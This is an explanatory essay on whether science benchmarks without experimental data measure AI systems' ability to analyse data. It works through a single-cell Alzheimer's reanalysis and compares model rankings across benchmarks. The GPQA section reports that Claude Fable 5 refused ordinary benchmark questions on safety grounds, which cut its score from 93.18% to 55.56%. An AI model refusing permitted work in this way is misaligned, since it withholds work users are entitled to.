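# What AI science benchmarks without experimental data leave out

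## How AI systems are tested on science, and how raw data become a finding

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers run a new model on the tasks, count the correct answers and publish the percentage. The best-known science benchmarks consist of written questions with short answers in biology, chemistry, physics and related fields. A language model can answer these questions from memory, by reasoning or by searching published text. Laboratory scientists, by contrast, spend much of their time taking measurements from an instrument and trying to establish what, if anything, the measurements show. Critics argue that a high score on the written questions is poor evidence that an AI system can do that work.

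The argument has become more pressing with the spread of AI agents, language models that can run code, use tools and work through many steps on their own. An agent given a folder of measurements can write an analysis script, run it, inspect the output and try again. A benchmark could test whether the agent's findings are sound, but only if it supplies data. Unlike a data-free question, a data-grounded task includes a dataset, and only an analysis of that dataset should yield the answer.

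The dispute rests on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Another 36.9% used what the review calls representative tasks, for which it gives exam-style science questions as an example. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence of construct validity. The review also covers subjects other than science and stops at 2024, so newer benchmarks may do better. A benchmark without such evidence may still be valid, but someone who reads "90% on graduate-level science" often has to guess what they can conclude from the score.

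### Four kinds of question without data

Data-free science questions come in four kinds, though a single question can mix them.

Some benchmarks test recall. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example question about how many paired tendons a small oval bone in the tail muscles of hummingbirds supports. A model that hasn't learned the anatomy has little to reason from.

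Other questions require reasoning from stated premises. In one from the same exam, the solver is given the definition of a random process on a graph and a list of five classes of graph, and must identify the class for which the process always settles into a uniform distribution. The question includes everything the solver needs except general mathematics.

Literature search differs in that the model has to find the paper containing the answer. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) introduced a biology benchmark with a literature-search section, LitQA2, whose questions require the full text of particular papers.

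The remaining kind is reading a published figure or table. In LAB-Bench's FigQA and TableQA sections, the model receives an image and answers a question about it, often by combining several elements of one figure. It doesn't receive the paper the image came from. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark's successor, was designed to remove this simplification. Figure questions are the easiest to confuse with data analysis because the model is given numbers, but someone has already cleaned the measurements, picked the comparison and decided what to plot.

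### GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, tests both recall and reasoning. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions so that a web search would not help much. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with open web access and more than 30 minutes per question averaged 34%, while experts in the relevant field reached 65%. Most developers now report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on this subset. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a table kept by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 96.3%.

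That leaves about seven questions wrong, and the top three entries are within two questions of each other, so the test can hardly distinguish the best models any more. The popular comparison with the experts' 65% also overstates the models' lead over experts, because experts scored 65% on the full set, while the Diamond subset keeps only questions that experts could answer.

A GPQA score can even change for reasons unrelated to a model's scientific knowledge. The testing company Vals AI ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with a second model answering any question that Fable 5 refused on safety grounds, and recorded 93.18% on GPQA Diamond. Counting the refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56%, as the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported.

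Humanity's Last Exam was designed to be harder, with questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. The organisers rejected any question that leading models of the day could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this test, and expert reviewers cut those to 2,500. At launch in January 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 55.5%, on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which uses only the 2,158 questions without images. Newer models have probably scored higher since.

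Two features limit what a biologist can learn from that number. According to *ReThinker* (2026), mathematics makes up 45% of the text-only questions, while biology and medicine make up about 10%. The organisers also banned open-ended questions because they wanted answers that a program could check. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that high accuracy "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

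Of these benchmarks, LAB-Bench comes closest to laboratory work. FutureHouse, an organisation that wants to automate scientific research, released it in July 2024 with 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. They cover literature, figures, tables, database lookups, faulty lab protocols, DNA sequences and the planning of cloning experiments. As in the other benchmarks, even the sequence and protocol questions supply no experimental data. A DNA string in a prompt is not a set of measurements, because the answer follows from the string by known rules.

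In 2024 every model scored below the human testers in almost every category, though the humans could use software tools and the models could not. Laurent and colleagues now describe several categories as nearly saturated or above human level, but say database lookups are still difficult. Models have passed the human score on the cloning questions, but that score was easy to beat because, as Rodriques admitted, many testers had not thought the long questions worth their time. He also called human-level results across the benchmark necessary but not sufficient for a useful scientific assistant.

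### From raw reads to a claim about disease

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures which genes are active in each of thousands of cells. A study of Alzheimer's disease shows how much processing happens between the instrument and the published figure. In 2019, Mathys and colleagues profiled about 80,000 cells from the prefrontal cortex of 48 people, 24 of whom had signs of the disease. (They sequenced cell nuclei rather than whole cells, but the analysis is similar.) Murphy, Fancy and Skene reanalyzed the raw data in *Avoiding false discoveries in single-cell RNA-seq* (2023) and got a very different result. The standard advice for each step of the analysis comes from Luecken and Theis's tutorial, *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* (2019).

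The sequencing machine produces reads, which are short stretches of genetic sequence. Each read carries a barcode that marks the droplet or well it came from. Software matches reads to genes and produces a count matrix, with a row for each barcode and a column for each gene. The analyst must then decide which barcodes represent single cells, since a droplet may have caught two cells or none. Murphy and colleagues started with 35.4 million barcodes and kept about 51,000. If the analyst chooses carelessly, two cells can be mistaken for one unusual cell. RNA from burst cells can also drift into other droplets and make a gene look active where it is not.

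Quality control removes damaged cells. Analysts check each cell's total count, the number of genes detected and the share of counts from mitochondrial genes. When a cell's membrane breaks, most of its RNA leaks out but the mitochondrial RNA stays behind, so a high mitochondrial share suggests a dying cell. Healthy cells that are respiring hard can also have a high share, so a strict limit can remove a real population. Published limits vary. The lung-cancer study *Single‐Cell Dissection of Inflammatory Suppression and Stemness Plasticity* accepted up to 20%, and *Mitophagy-associated biomarkers and macrophage involvement in pulmonary arterial hypertension* only 5%, though differences between tissues may justify some of the gap. Murphy and colleagues used 10%. Mathys and colleagues had filtered by groups of cells instead, and kept more than 16,000 nuclei above that limit, some with over 75%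 mitochondrial reads. Luecken and Theis encourage analysts to revisit their limits when the results of later steps make no sense, but warn against adjusting them to improve a statistical test.

Normalisation makes cells comparable. The usual method divides each gene's count by the cell's total, multiplies by a constant and takes log(*x* + 1) of the result. A gene with 10 counts out of 5,000 in one cell then gets the same value as a gene with 20 out of 10,000 in another. The second cell's higher total may only mean that the machine captured more of its RNA, but if the cell really contained twice as much, normalisation hides that difference. Samples processed separately also differ for technical reasons, and these differences are called batch effects. Software can correct for them, but it can also remove real biological differences.

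Next the analyst picks the genes that vary most between cells, typically 1,000 to 5,000. The exact number matters fairly little. Luecken and Theis cite work in which using 200 to 2,400 genes gave similar results. The main danger is picking genes that vary only because of batch effects.

Dimension reduction then compresses those genes into a few combined variables. The analyst chooses how many to keep, and keeping too few can hide a rare cell type. For plots, other methods reduce the data to two dimensions. One of the most popular, t-SNE, can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so an analyst who counts cell types by eye on such a plot may mistake artefacts for cell types.

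Clustering links each cell to its nearest neighbours and looks for densely connected groups. A resolution setting controls how fine the groups are. Too low a setting merges distinct cell types, and too high a setting splits one type into several because of noise. The algorithm returns clusters even if the cells don't form biologically distinct groups.

To identify a cluster of cells, analysts look for marker genes, which are more active inside the cluster than outside it. The algorithm has already grouped the cells by gene activity, so a test for differences in gene activity between clusters is bound to find some. Luecken and Theis obtained "significant" marker genes even from clusters of random data. The ranking of the genes is still useful, but the *p*-values are not evidence that a cluster is real.

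To name the cell types, the analyst compares each group's marker genes with reference atlases and earlier papers. The benchmark BAISBench grades AI systems on this step. The analyst has to choose a level of detail, such as T cells or two subtypes of T cell, and avoid mistaking a temporary state for a separate type. A wrong label affects every later statement about that group.

The Alzheimer's study went wrong when it compared patients with controls. Mathys and colleagues' cell-level test treated every cell as an independent observation, even though cells from the same person resemble each other. At a false discovery rate of 5%, meaning that about one in twenty flagged genes should be a false alarm, the test flagged 14,274 genes. The original paper narrowed these to 1,031 with stricter limits and a second, patient-level model. Murphy and colleagues took the same processed data, added up the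 counts for each person and cell type, and found 26 genes.

A test that flags fewer genes isn't necessarily better, since a cautious test can miss real differences. Murphy and colleagues got stronger evidence by shuffling the patient labels 100 times, which mixed patients and controls at random. The cell-level test still flagged large numbers of genes, while the per-person test did not. *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* reports the same failure of the cell-level test in simulated data with no difference between the groups. Some researchers now run both tests. For example, *Redistribution of peripheral blood immune cell subsets and remodeling of intercellular communication*, a study of Behçet's disease, treats its cell-level list as a discovery screen and adds a per-donor analysis.

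Choices made before the test also affect the result. When Murphy and colleagues repeated the per-person test after their own quality control, they found 16 genes. Only two, *NAMPT* and *PTPRG*, appear in both of their lists for the same cell type.

A list of genes is a computed result, from which a scientist draws a conclusion about the world with the help of background knowledge. Most of the genes in the original analysis came from neurons, the most abundant cells in the data, which would suggest that the disease affects neurons. In the reanalysis of the same processed data, 25 of the 26 genes came from microglia, the brain's immune cells. Murphy and colleagues find this more plausible partly because genetic studies had already linked Alzheimer's risk to microglia. Their argument is reasonable, but it relies on evidence from outside the 48 brains. They also accept that such a short list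 may worry readers, and propose combining several studies to detect differences that one study is too small to show.

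## The argument against questions without data, premise by premise

Murphy and colleagues reached a different account of Alzheimer's disease from the same measurements, mainly by choosing a different statistical test. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam call for no decision of that kind, because they supply no dataset to analyse. The critics' argument starts from this gap. Put together from several papers, it runs as follows:

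1. Empirical discovery means drawing from observations a conclusion that the literature does not already contain.
2. This takes abilities that a data-free question never exercises, such as judging the quality of data, choosing an analysis, noticing that a result makes no sense and revising the analysis.
3. A test that does not exercise an ability can measure it only by correlation, meaning that systems with high scores on the test also tend to have the ability.
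4. For data-free questions, the correlation is too weak, or nobody has shown that it exists.

If all four premises hold, a high score on questions without data is poor evidence that an AI system can make empirical discoveries, though it may still be able to make them.

Premise 1 requires a new conclusion but not a new dataset. Requiring new data as well would exclude Murphy and colleagues' reanalysis, which used measurements from a study published four years earlier.

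### Who holds which premise

Luo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery*, come closest to stating premise 1. They built BAISBench and criticise several earlier benchmarks as "primarily knowledge-driven". They write that new insights in biology come from analysing newly generated datasets "rather than from static background information alone". They also expect an analyst to combine computed results with prior knowledge, so "alone" is an important qualifier. They concede that their own discovery questions test whether a system can recover published conclusions, so BAISBench doesn't measure discovery in the sense of premise 1 either.

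*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), which presents OpenAI's benchmark of simulated problems in genetics and medicine, gives the fullest account of the abilities in premise 2. It distinguishes routine analysis, in which the analyst receives a clean dataset and precise instructions about what to compute, from end-to-end analysis, in which the data arrive from a laboratory or clinic in unknown condition. In the second kind, the analyst has to work out which questions the data can answer, look for outliers, batch effects and typing errors, choose a model, and revisit earlier steps if the result looks wrong. Someone will then act on the conclusion, for example by continuing or dropping a drug project.

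Li and Ho make this criticism of benchmarks that supply data but leave the agent little to decide. It applies even more strongly to questions without data, though Li and Ho don't make that claim.

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) presents a milder version of premise 2. It introduces a benchmark built on real datasets, but it also calls knowledge and reasoning "a vital measure of scientific capability". It objects that many real tasks also require other work, such as database queries, experiments, coding and analysis. GPQA and LAB-Bench date from a time when people used language models mainly as chatbots, and developers still use these benchmarks even though models can now do some of this other work.

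The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory makes a harsher criticism in *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025). The paper divides research into reviewing evidence, forming ideas, carrying out experiments and interpreting results, and places broad knowledge tests mainly under reviewing evidence. The laboratory accepts that Humanity's Last Exam demands more complex reasoning, but objects that existing tests present inquiry as "a static, closed-domain question-answering task" and so omit the creative and self-correcting parts of science.

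All of these critics were introducing their own benchmarks, which gave them a reason to stress what the older ones lack. Their premises should therefore be checked, but this motive doesn't make them false. The critics also tend to leave premise 3 implicit, although the argument needs it. Without it, a defender of written questions could accept that they exercise none of the relevant abilities and still treat the scores as a direct measurement of those abilities.

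### Discoveries that needed no new measurements

Mathematics is a counterexample to the claim that discovery requires data. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes him as saying he discovered the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop and use Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

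Theoretical physics offers a similar case. In autumn 2026 OpenAI submitted an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. A committee of five outside experts reviewed it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can determine whether such a proof is valid. The hard part was confirming that the proved theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. OpenAI's first formal statement of the theorem was slightly too weak to confirm this, so the committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

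Both results are major discoveries that needed no new measurement. They refute the slogan "no data, no discovery", but not premise 1, which covers only empirical discovery. The Yang–Mills proof establishes that a theory is mathematically sound, but physicists still need experiments to find out whether particles behave as the theory predicts.

The mathematical cases limit the critics' argument against existing benchmarks. The many mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam test mathematical reasoning directly, so they don't need a dataset, although a question with a known answer is still much easier than an open conjecture. The critics' argument does apply to the biology questions, and to anyone who treats the overall percentage as a measure of laboratory science.

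The two proofs are also not evidence that AI can analyse experiments. Lean rejects an invalid step, but single-cell software does not warn the user when an analysis is unsound. A system that works well with a strict checker may do worse when it has to find its own mistakes.

Literature-based discovery is a harder case for the critics because its results concern the physical world. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels, typically in the fingers, close up in the cold. He drew the idea from published articles, without running an experiment. He had found 25 articles connecting fish oil with certain changes in the blood, and 34 others on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's. No citations linked the two groups, and nobody had published the inference that joined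 them.

A clinical trial soon supported the idea. In a letter to a journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson presented the trial as support for his claim that unconnected literatures can be a source of new knowledge. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports the trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to capsules of fish oil or olive oil. They cooled the patients and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 minutes after six weeks.

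The trial also narrowed the hypothesis. Fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, but not those with the secondary form, which accompanies another disease. Among the primary patients whose attacks the researchers could trigger at the start, 5 of 11 on fish oil later had no attack when cooled, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. With groups this small, different outcomes in one or two patients could have changed the result. It is unclear whether Swanson's paper prompted the trial.

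Swanson's case shows that a reader can produce a new and valuable hypothesis from published text alone. Premise 1 holds only if "discovery" means establishing a conclusion and not just proposing it. That is a reasonable use of the word, but proposing hypotheses is still a real part of science, and it can be done without data. A benchmark could measure it directly without supplying a dataset. LitQA2, the literature-search section of LAB-Bench, doesn't measure it because its answers already appear in particular papers, while Swanson's hypothesis had not appeared in any.

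A literature-based hypothesis also depends on how well other people analysed their data. Someone who looked for such links after the original Alzheimer's study came out could have built a hypothesis on neuron genes that mostly dropped out of the results in Murphy and colleagues' reanalysis. Careful reading would not have revealed the problem unless the reader had suspected the statistical test.

### How much data analysis fits into a written question

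The "never" in premise 2 is too strong. Suppose a question describes a group of cells with few reads, 40% of them mitochondrial, and the solver must say what probably happened and what to check before removing the cells. A good answer would mention that the cells may be dying, but that healthy cells with high respiration can look similar. The solver needs some judgement about data quality to answer this, even though the question supplies no dataset.

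But whoever wrote this question has already picked out the group and reported the two numbers that matter. An analyst with the full dataset might have thirty groups and a hundred possible checks, with nothing to mark the group that deserves attention. The question tests whether a solver can interpret a warning sign, but not whether the solver can find it.

An example from BAISBench shows why the difference matters. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, write code for a standard single-cell analysis. GPT-4o set such strict quality limits that the code discarded too many cells and genes, and the researchers corrected the limits by hand to make the comparison fair. A model can know what quality control is for and still make this mistake, because the obvious clue is how little data remains after the code has run. GPT-4o is old by now, so this example is no guide to how current models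 perform.

Li and Ho found a different weakness in newer models. In the selected GeneBench-Pro attempts they read, the models had often noticed a problem in the data but treated it as a local cleaning issue, then continued with a method that the problem should have ruled out. Li and Ho call this a gap between noticing and acting.

In one example, the agent has to estimate how a genetic variant affects the amount of a protein, using measurements of six fragments of that protein. GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol both removed four faulty calibration runs. GPT-5.5 then averaged all six fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol checked how each fragment's measurements varied with the genetic variant and correctly left out two fragments that disagreed with the rest.

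A data-free question could test one link in that chain by stating that two fragments disagree and asking the solver to choose what to do. It couldn't test whether the solver would think to compare the fragments, or would still remember the disagreement several steps later. This supports premise 2 only moderately, because Li and Ho relied on a selection of attempts and on the models' own summaries of their reasoning, which don't show how common the gap is. The gap is also narrowing, with GPT-5.6 Sol passing 28.7% of attempts across the benchmark, compared with 12.0% for GPT-5.5.

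A question with a data table pasted into the prompt falls between the two kinds of question. Suppose the table lists a blood measurement for each of twenty patients, and one value is a thousand times larger than the others because someone recorded it in the wrong unit. The solver has to spot the error, decide how to handle it and choose a comparison. If the measurements are new, the answer can't come from memory. The question requires several of the abilities in premise 2 and meets the definition of a data-grounded task.

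Now suppose the prompt gives only the average for each group and a *p*-value. The solver still receives numbers, but someone else has found the error, removed it and picked the test, so only interpretation remains. The "experimental reasoning" task in *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* mainly tests this stage. The models receive experimental results, often as images, and have to interpret trends and reach conclusions. They were weakest at comparing results. Such a task measures something that a recall question misses, but a model could do well on it without cleaning a dataset.

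Some datasets are also too large to paste into a prompt or check by eye. Murphy and colleagues kept about 51,000 cells, and a table with a column for each cell and a row for each of some 20,000 genes would hold about a billion numbers. An agent has to decide which summaries and plots to make before it can see anything in a dataset that large, and a poor choice may hide the problem.

Whether a task includes data is therefore a rough guide to what it measures, but the number of decisions it leaves to the solver matters more. The messy table of twenty patients may leave more decisions than a folder of a million cells with instructions for every step. Li and Ho make the same point when they criticize routine analyses. Premise 2 is most convincing as the claim that data-free questions exercise these abilities only in part, and leave out the search for problems and the work of carrying a correction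 through a long analysis.

### Written scores as indirect evidence

Premise 3 seems obvious. A written driving test, for example, doesn't test whether someone can steer. A licensing office that dropped the road test would be assuming that people who know the rules can also drive. That assumption might be correct, but the office would need accident records or road-test results to know.

The premise is stronger when people assume that a correlation found in humans also holds for machines. On GPQA, experts in the relevant field scored far higher than skilled non-experts, so among people a high score is a fair sign of scientific training. Many people with that training have also spent years working with real measurements. Because training leads to both the score and the practical skill, an employer could reasonably guess that a high scorer knows how to handle a dataset.

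A language model can learn the facts in a graduate course from text, without the laboratory work that a student would do alongside it. The correlation in humans is therefore weak evidence about models. Models could show a separate correlation, since developers also train them on code and a model that improves in one area often improves in others, but establishing that would take evidence from models.

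Premise 3 also needs adjusting because written questions partly exercise some of the relevant abilities. A correct answer to the question about dying cells is direct evidence that a solver can interpret one warning sign, but only indirect evidence that the solver can complete an analysis in which such signs are hard to find. The further a question is from the full task, the more its value depends on how well performance on the two correlates.

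### The case for keeping data-free questions

The best reply to the critics is that most of their argument is right, but questions without data are still worth keeping because they are cheap and easy to score, and they test knowledge that every analysis needs.

The difference in cost is large. Li and Ho estimate that an expert would need 10 to 40 hours for a typical GeneBench-Pro problem. At their rates of $100 to $200 an hour, one attempt would cost between $1,000 and $8,000. The non-experts who tried GPQA spent a little over half an hour on each question. High costs limit comparisons with humans. For BAISBench, five bioinformaticians divided up 193 discovery questions, so only one person answered each question. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure how much bioinformaticians differ from one another.

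Cheap questions also allow larger tests, which can detect smaller differences. For a score near 50%, the choice of questions alone produces a margin of error of about 2 percentage points on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and up to about 9 points on the 129 problems of GeneBench-Pro. A developer checking whether a new version of a model is slightly better may learn more from the larger test, if it measures something the developer cares about.

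On scoring, the defenders can cite Li and Ho's warning that real data often allow several sound analyses. Suppose a task has six decisions, and at each one a competent analyst has a 90% chance of making the same choice as the answer key's writer. If every different choice changes the answer, the analyst will match the key only 53% of the time (0.9⁶), even without making a mistake. A question about hummingbird anatomy avoids this problem. Li and Ho responded by simulating their data so that one answer would be right, but they accept that simulated data lack some of the irregularities of real studies.

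Clean scoring also has limits. For example, Claude Fable 5's refusals affected its GPQA Diamond score. Even with a clear answer key, a score can be a poor measure of research ability.

The claim about knowledge has the most direct support, which comes from a benchmark built on data. BioMysteryBench includes 23 problems that a panel of up to five experts per question failed to solve. Claude Opus 4.6 solved them in 23.5% of its attempts. Anthropic examined the model's work and found that one of its main advantages was what it already knew. While analysing the data, the model could sometimes draw on its memory where a person would have had to combine several databases or pool the results of many studies.

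This is suggestive, but Anthropic didn't test how the model would have done without that knowledge. Many of the successes were also hard to repeat. Of the problems in this group that Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 44% only once or twice in five attempts. Anthropic also describes a problem that human experts could solve but on which prior knowledge misled Claude. An analyst who expects a particular result can be slow to accept data that contradict it.

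If every analysis needs knowledge, a low score on a knowledge test suggests that a model will struggle with analysis, but a high score is not enough to show that it will do well. A low score may matter less for an agent that can search a database instead of remembering the fact, although the agent still has to realise that it should look. GPQA Diamond no longer separates the leading models, whose scores are close to perfect. One more correct answer about organic chemistry is very weak evidence of what these models would do with a faulty batch of samples.

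Short written questions without data can also help to find out why an agent failed a long analysis, and the critics' argument doesn't affect this use. If GPT-5.5 averages six fragments when two of them are misleading, a tester can describe the disagreement in words and ask the model what to do. A wrong answer points to missing knowledge, while a right answer suggests that the model had the knowledge but didn't look for the problem or didn't apply what it knew. The tester can't separate these explanations from the long task alone, especially when the grader gives no credit for intermediate steps, as in GeneBench-Pro.

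So the critics need to establish premise 4, but not that data-free questions are worthless. The weaker version of the premise is that the correlation is unproven, which leaves anyone who cites a GPQA score as a sign of research ability to prove it. The stronger version is that the correlation is too weak, and only results from models that have taken both kinds of test can support that claim.

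## Whether scores on knowledge questions predict scores on data analysis

Critics of data-free tests often fail to separate the claim that models score lower on tasks involving real research material from the claim that the ranking of the models changes. Premise 4 depends on the ranking. If every model lost 20 points on tasks with data, the model with the highest score on a data-free test would still be the best at those tasks. If the ranking changed, someone who chose a model by its GPQA score might choose badly. There is good evidence that scores fall but little evidence about the ranking, because few models have published scores on both kinds of test and GPQA hardly separates the best ones any more.

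### How far scores fall

For *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics to choose research projects that interested them. The specialists split the projects into 43 recurring tasks, such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction. The resulting benchmark, Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE), has 1,125 questions. On it, GPT-5 scored 0.60 in chemistry and physics, 0.69 in biology and 0.75 in materials science, compared with 0.86 on GPQA Diamond.

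Song and colleagues conclude that the older tests are "insufficient proxies for scientific discovery". But the gap is weak evidence about data analysis, because SDE also consists of written questions with multiple-choice or short answers. Some include measurements, while others require general knowledge of materials science or of how to use simulation software. The team took some questions from existing benchmarks, such as GPQA.

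The averages also hide large differences. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis, planning how to make a molecule by working backwards from it. It scored only 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum, a record of how its atoms respond to a magnetic field. The NMR questions are among the closest to laboratory data, so the low score fits the critics' view. But there are only 31 of these questions, and we can't tell from the score whether the model had trouble with the measurements or the chemistry.

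*LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) comes closer to testing the effect of data, because it includes both text-only tasks and tasks that come with files. Life scientists wrote its 750 tasks for OpenAI, and 53% of them include files such as spreadsheets, images or raw instrument output. Each task is graded against a list of criteria worth points, and a model passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. GPT-Rosalind, a model specialised for the life sciences, passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks and 28.1% of those with files or web links. GPT-5.5 passed 29.9% and 21.9%, respectively.

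The tasks with files may also differ from the others in other ways. In one, the model receives gene-activity measurements from a slice of a cervical tumour and must sort the measured spots into four groups, name the main cell type in each and recommend drugs for the patient. A text-only version could also be difficult, since the model would still have to know which drugs suit which tumours. Liu and colleagues found that design and analysis tasks made up 60.9% of the hardest third of the benchmark. If those tasks also come with files more often, part of the fall in scores is due to the type of work.

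GPT-Rosalind outscored GPT-5.5 by 15.2 points on the text-only tasks and by 6.2 points on the data analysis tasks. Two models can be ranked in only two ways, so the matching order is little evidence that the ranking is stable.

### Harder questions or a different ability

A fall in scores doesn't require a second ability, because the questions may simply be harder. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a formula that makes this easy to see:

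score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 0.5.

If α = 1 for both tests, GPT-5's score of 0.86 on GPQA Diamond puts its capability about 1.8 units above that test's difficulty. Its average score over the SDE scenarios was 0.658, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*, which puts its capability about 0.65 units above SDE's difficulty. If SDE is 1.2 units harder than GPQA Diamond, the formula explains the whole gap between the two scores with a single ability.

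Some of the SDE questions are hard, including tasks that human experts can't do without software, such as inferring the spin state of a metal compound from its structure alone. Song and colleagues also found that the leading models of four companies tended to do well and badly on the same scenarios, with rank correlations above 0.8 between every pair of models in chemistry and physics. This would be expected if some scenarios are hard for everyone, but similar training data could also produce the pattern, an explanation Song and colleagues consider plausible.

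Under the formula, a model with a higher *C* scores higher on every benchmark, easy or hard, apart from chance. So a change in ranking between benchmarks that is too large to be chance would be evidence of a second ability.

SDE offers some evidence of this kind. Besides asking the questions, Song and colleagues tested several models on eight projects. In each project, the model proposes a candidate solution, a program evaluates it, and the model uses the result to improve its next proposal. No model led on all eight. In one project, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched 1.37 million metal compounds for the one whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field. All three found it within 100 proposals, although no model had done well on questions about such compounds.

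In retrosynthesis, by contrast, the top models scored well on the questions but often proposed invalid molecules or reactions when they had to plan a whole route. The older GPT-4o did best on that project, ahead of GPT-5.

These reversals show that one model can be better than another at answering questions about a subject but worse at carrying out a project in it. They are less informative about analyzing raw data, because the models received a program's score for each candidate, much as they would receive Lean's check of whether a proof is valid. Song and colleagues also used only one search strategy and one way of prompting, and another strategy might have produced different winners.

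### Models that have taken several tests

The most direct way to check the ranking is to compare models with published scores on several benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks in the table below, BixBench3 and GeneBench-Pro, supply data. In BixBench3, agents repeat the analyses of published biology papers. Its scores come from the leaderboard in Edison Scientific's *BixBench3*. The GeneBench-Pro scores are those Li and Ho report for each model at its best setting. The GPQA scores come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which also lists scores on the Coding Agent Index, which measures how well agents write and repair software. A dash means these sources give no score.

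| Model | GPQA Diamond | Coding Agent Index | BixBench3 | GeneBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 80.0 | 0.480 | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.9% | 77.4 | – | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.3% | 74.6 | – | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 72.5 | 0.460 | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.6% | 76.4 | 0.431 | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | – | 0.421 | 8.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | – | – | 0.463 | 4.6% |
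| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 42.7 | 0.248 | 3.1% |

Rank correlation measures how far two tests agree on the order of the models. For each model, take the difference *d* between its rank on one test and its rank on the other. With *n* models and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The rank correlation equals 1 if the order is the same on both tests and −1 if it is reversed. A value near 0 means that rank on one test does not predict rank on the other.

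Six models in the table have scores on both BixBench3 and GeneBench-Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol comes first and Gemini 3.1 Pro last on both. GLM 5.2 is second on BixBench3 but fifth on GeneBench-Pro, and the models ranked third to fifth on BixBench3 are each one place higher on GeneBench-Pro. The squared differences in rank add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 72/210, or 0.66. Without GLM 5.2, the other five models are in the same order on both tests.

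GLM 5.2 may be better at carrying out an analysis than at choosing one, since BixBench3 gives the agent a general plan and GeneBench-Pro doesn't. But the models also ran at different settings. Li and Ho tested GLM 5.2 at "high" reasoning effort, while Opus 4.8's best score, 16.0%, came from its "max" setting. Opus 4.8 scored 9.0% at "high" and 4.3% at "low", the latter slightly below GLM 5.2's score. Differences between the models' scores may therefore partly reflect how much reasoning each was allowed.

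Small differences in score also have a large effect on ρ. GLM 5.2 and Opus 4.8 are only 0.003 apart on BixBench3, which has 20 tasks. If they swapped places, ρ would rise from 0.66 to 0.83. Rankings also vary within GeneBench-Pro. On the 50 problems that OpenAI gave to Artificial Analysis for independent testing, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 6.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 4.8%, which reverses their order on the full set. For the same six models, the rank correlation between these 50 problems and the full set of 129 is 0.83, even though the full set includes the 50. A value of 0.66 between two different benchmarks is therefore not very low.

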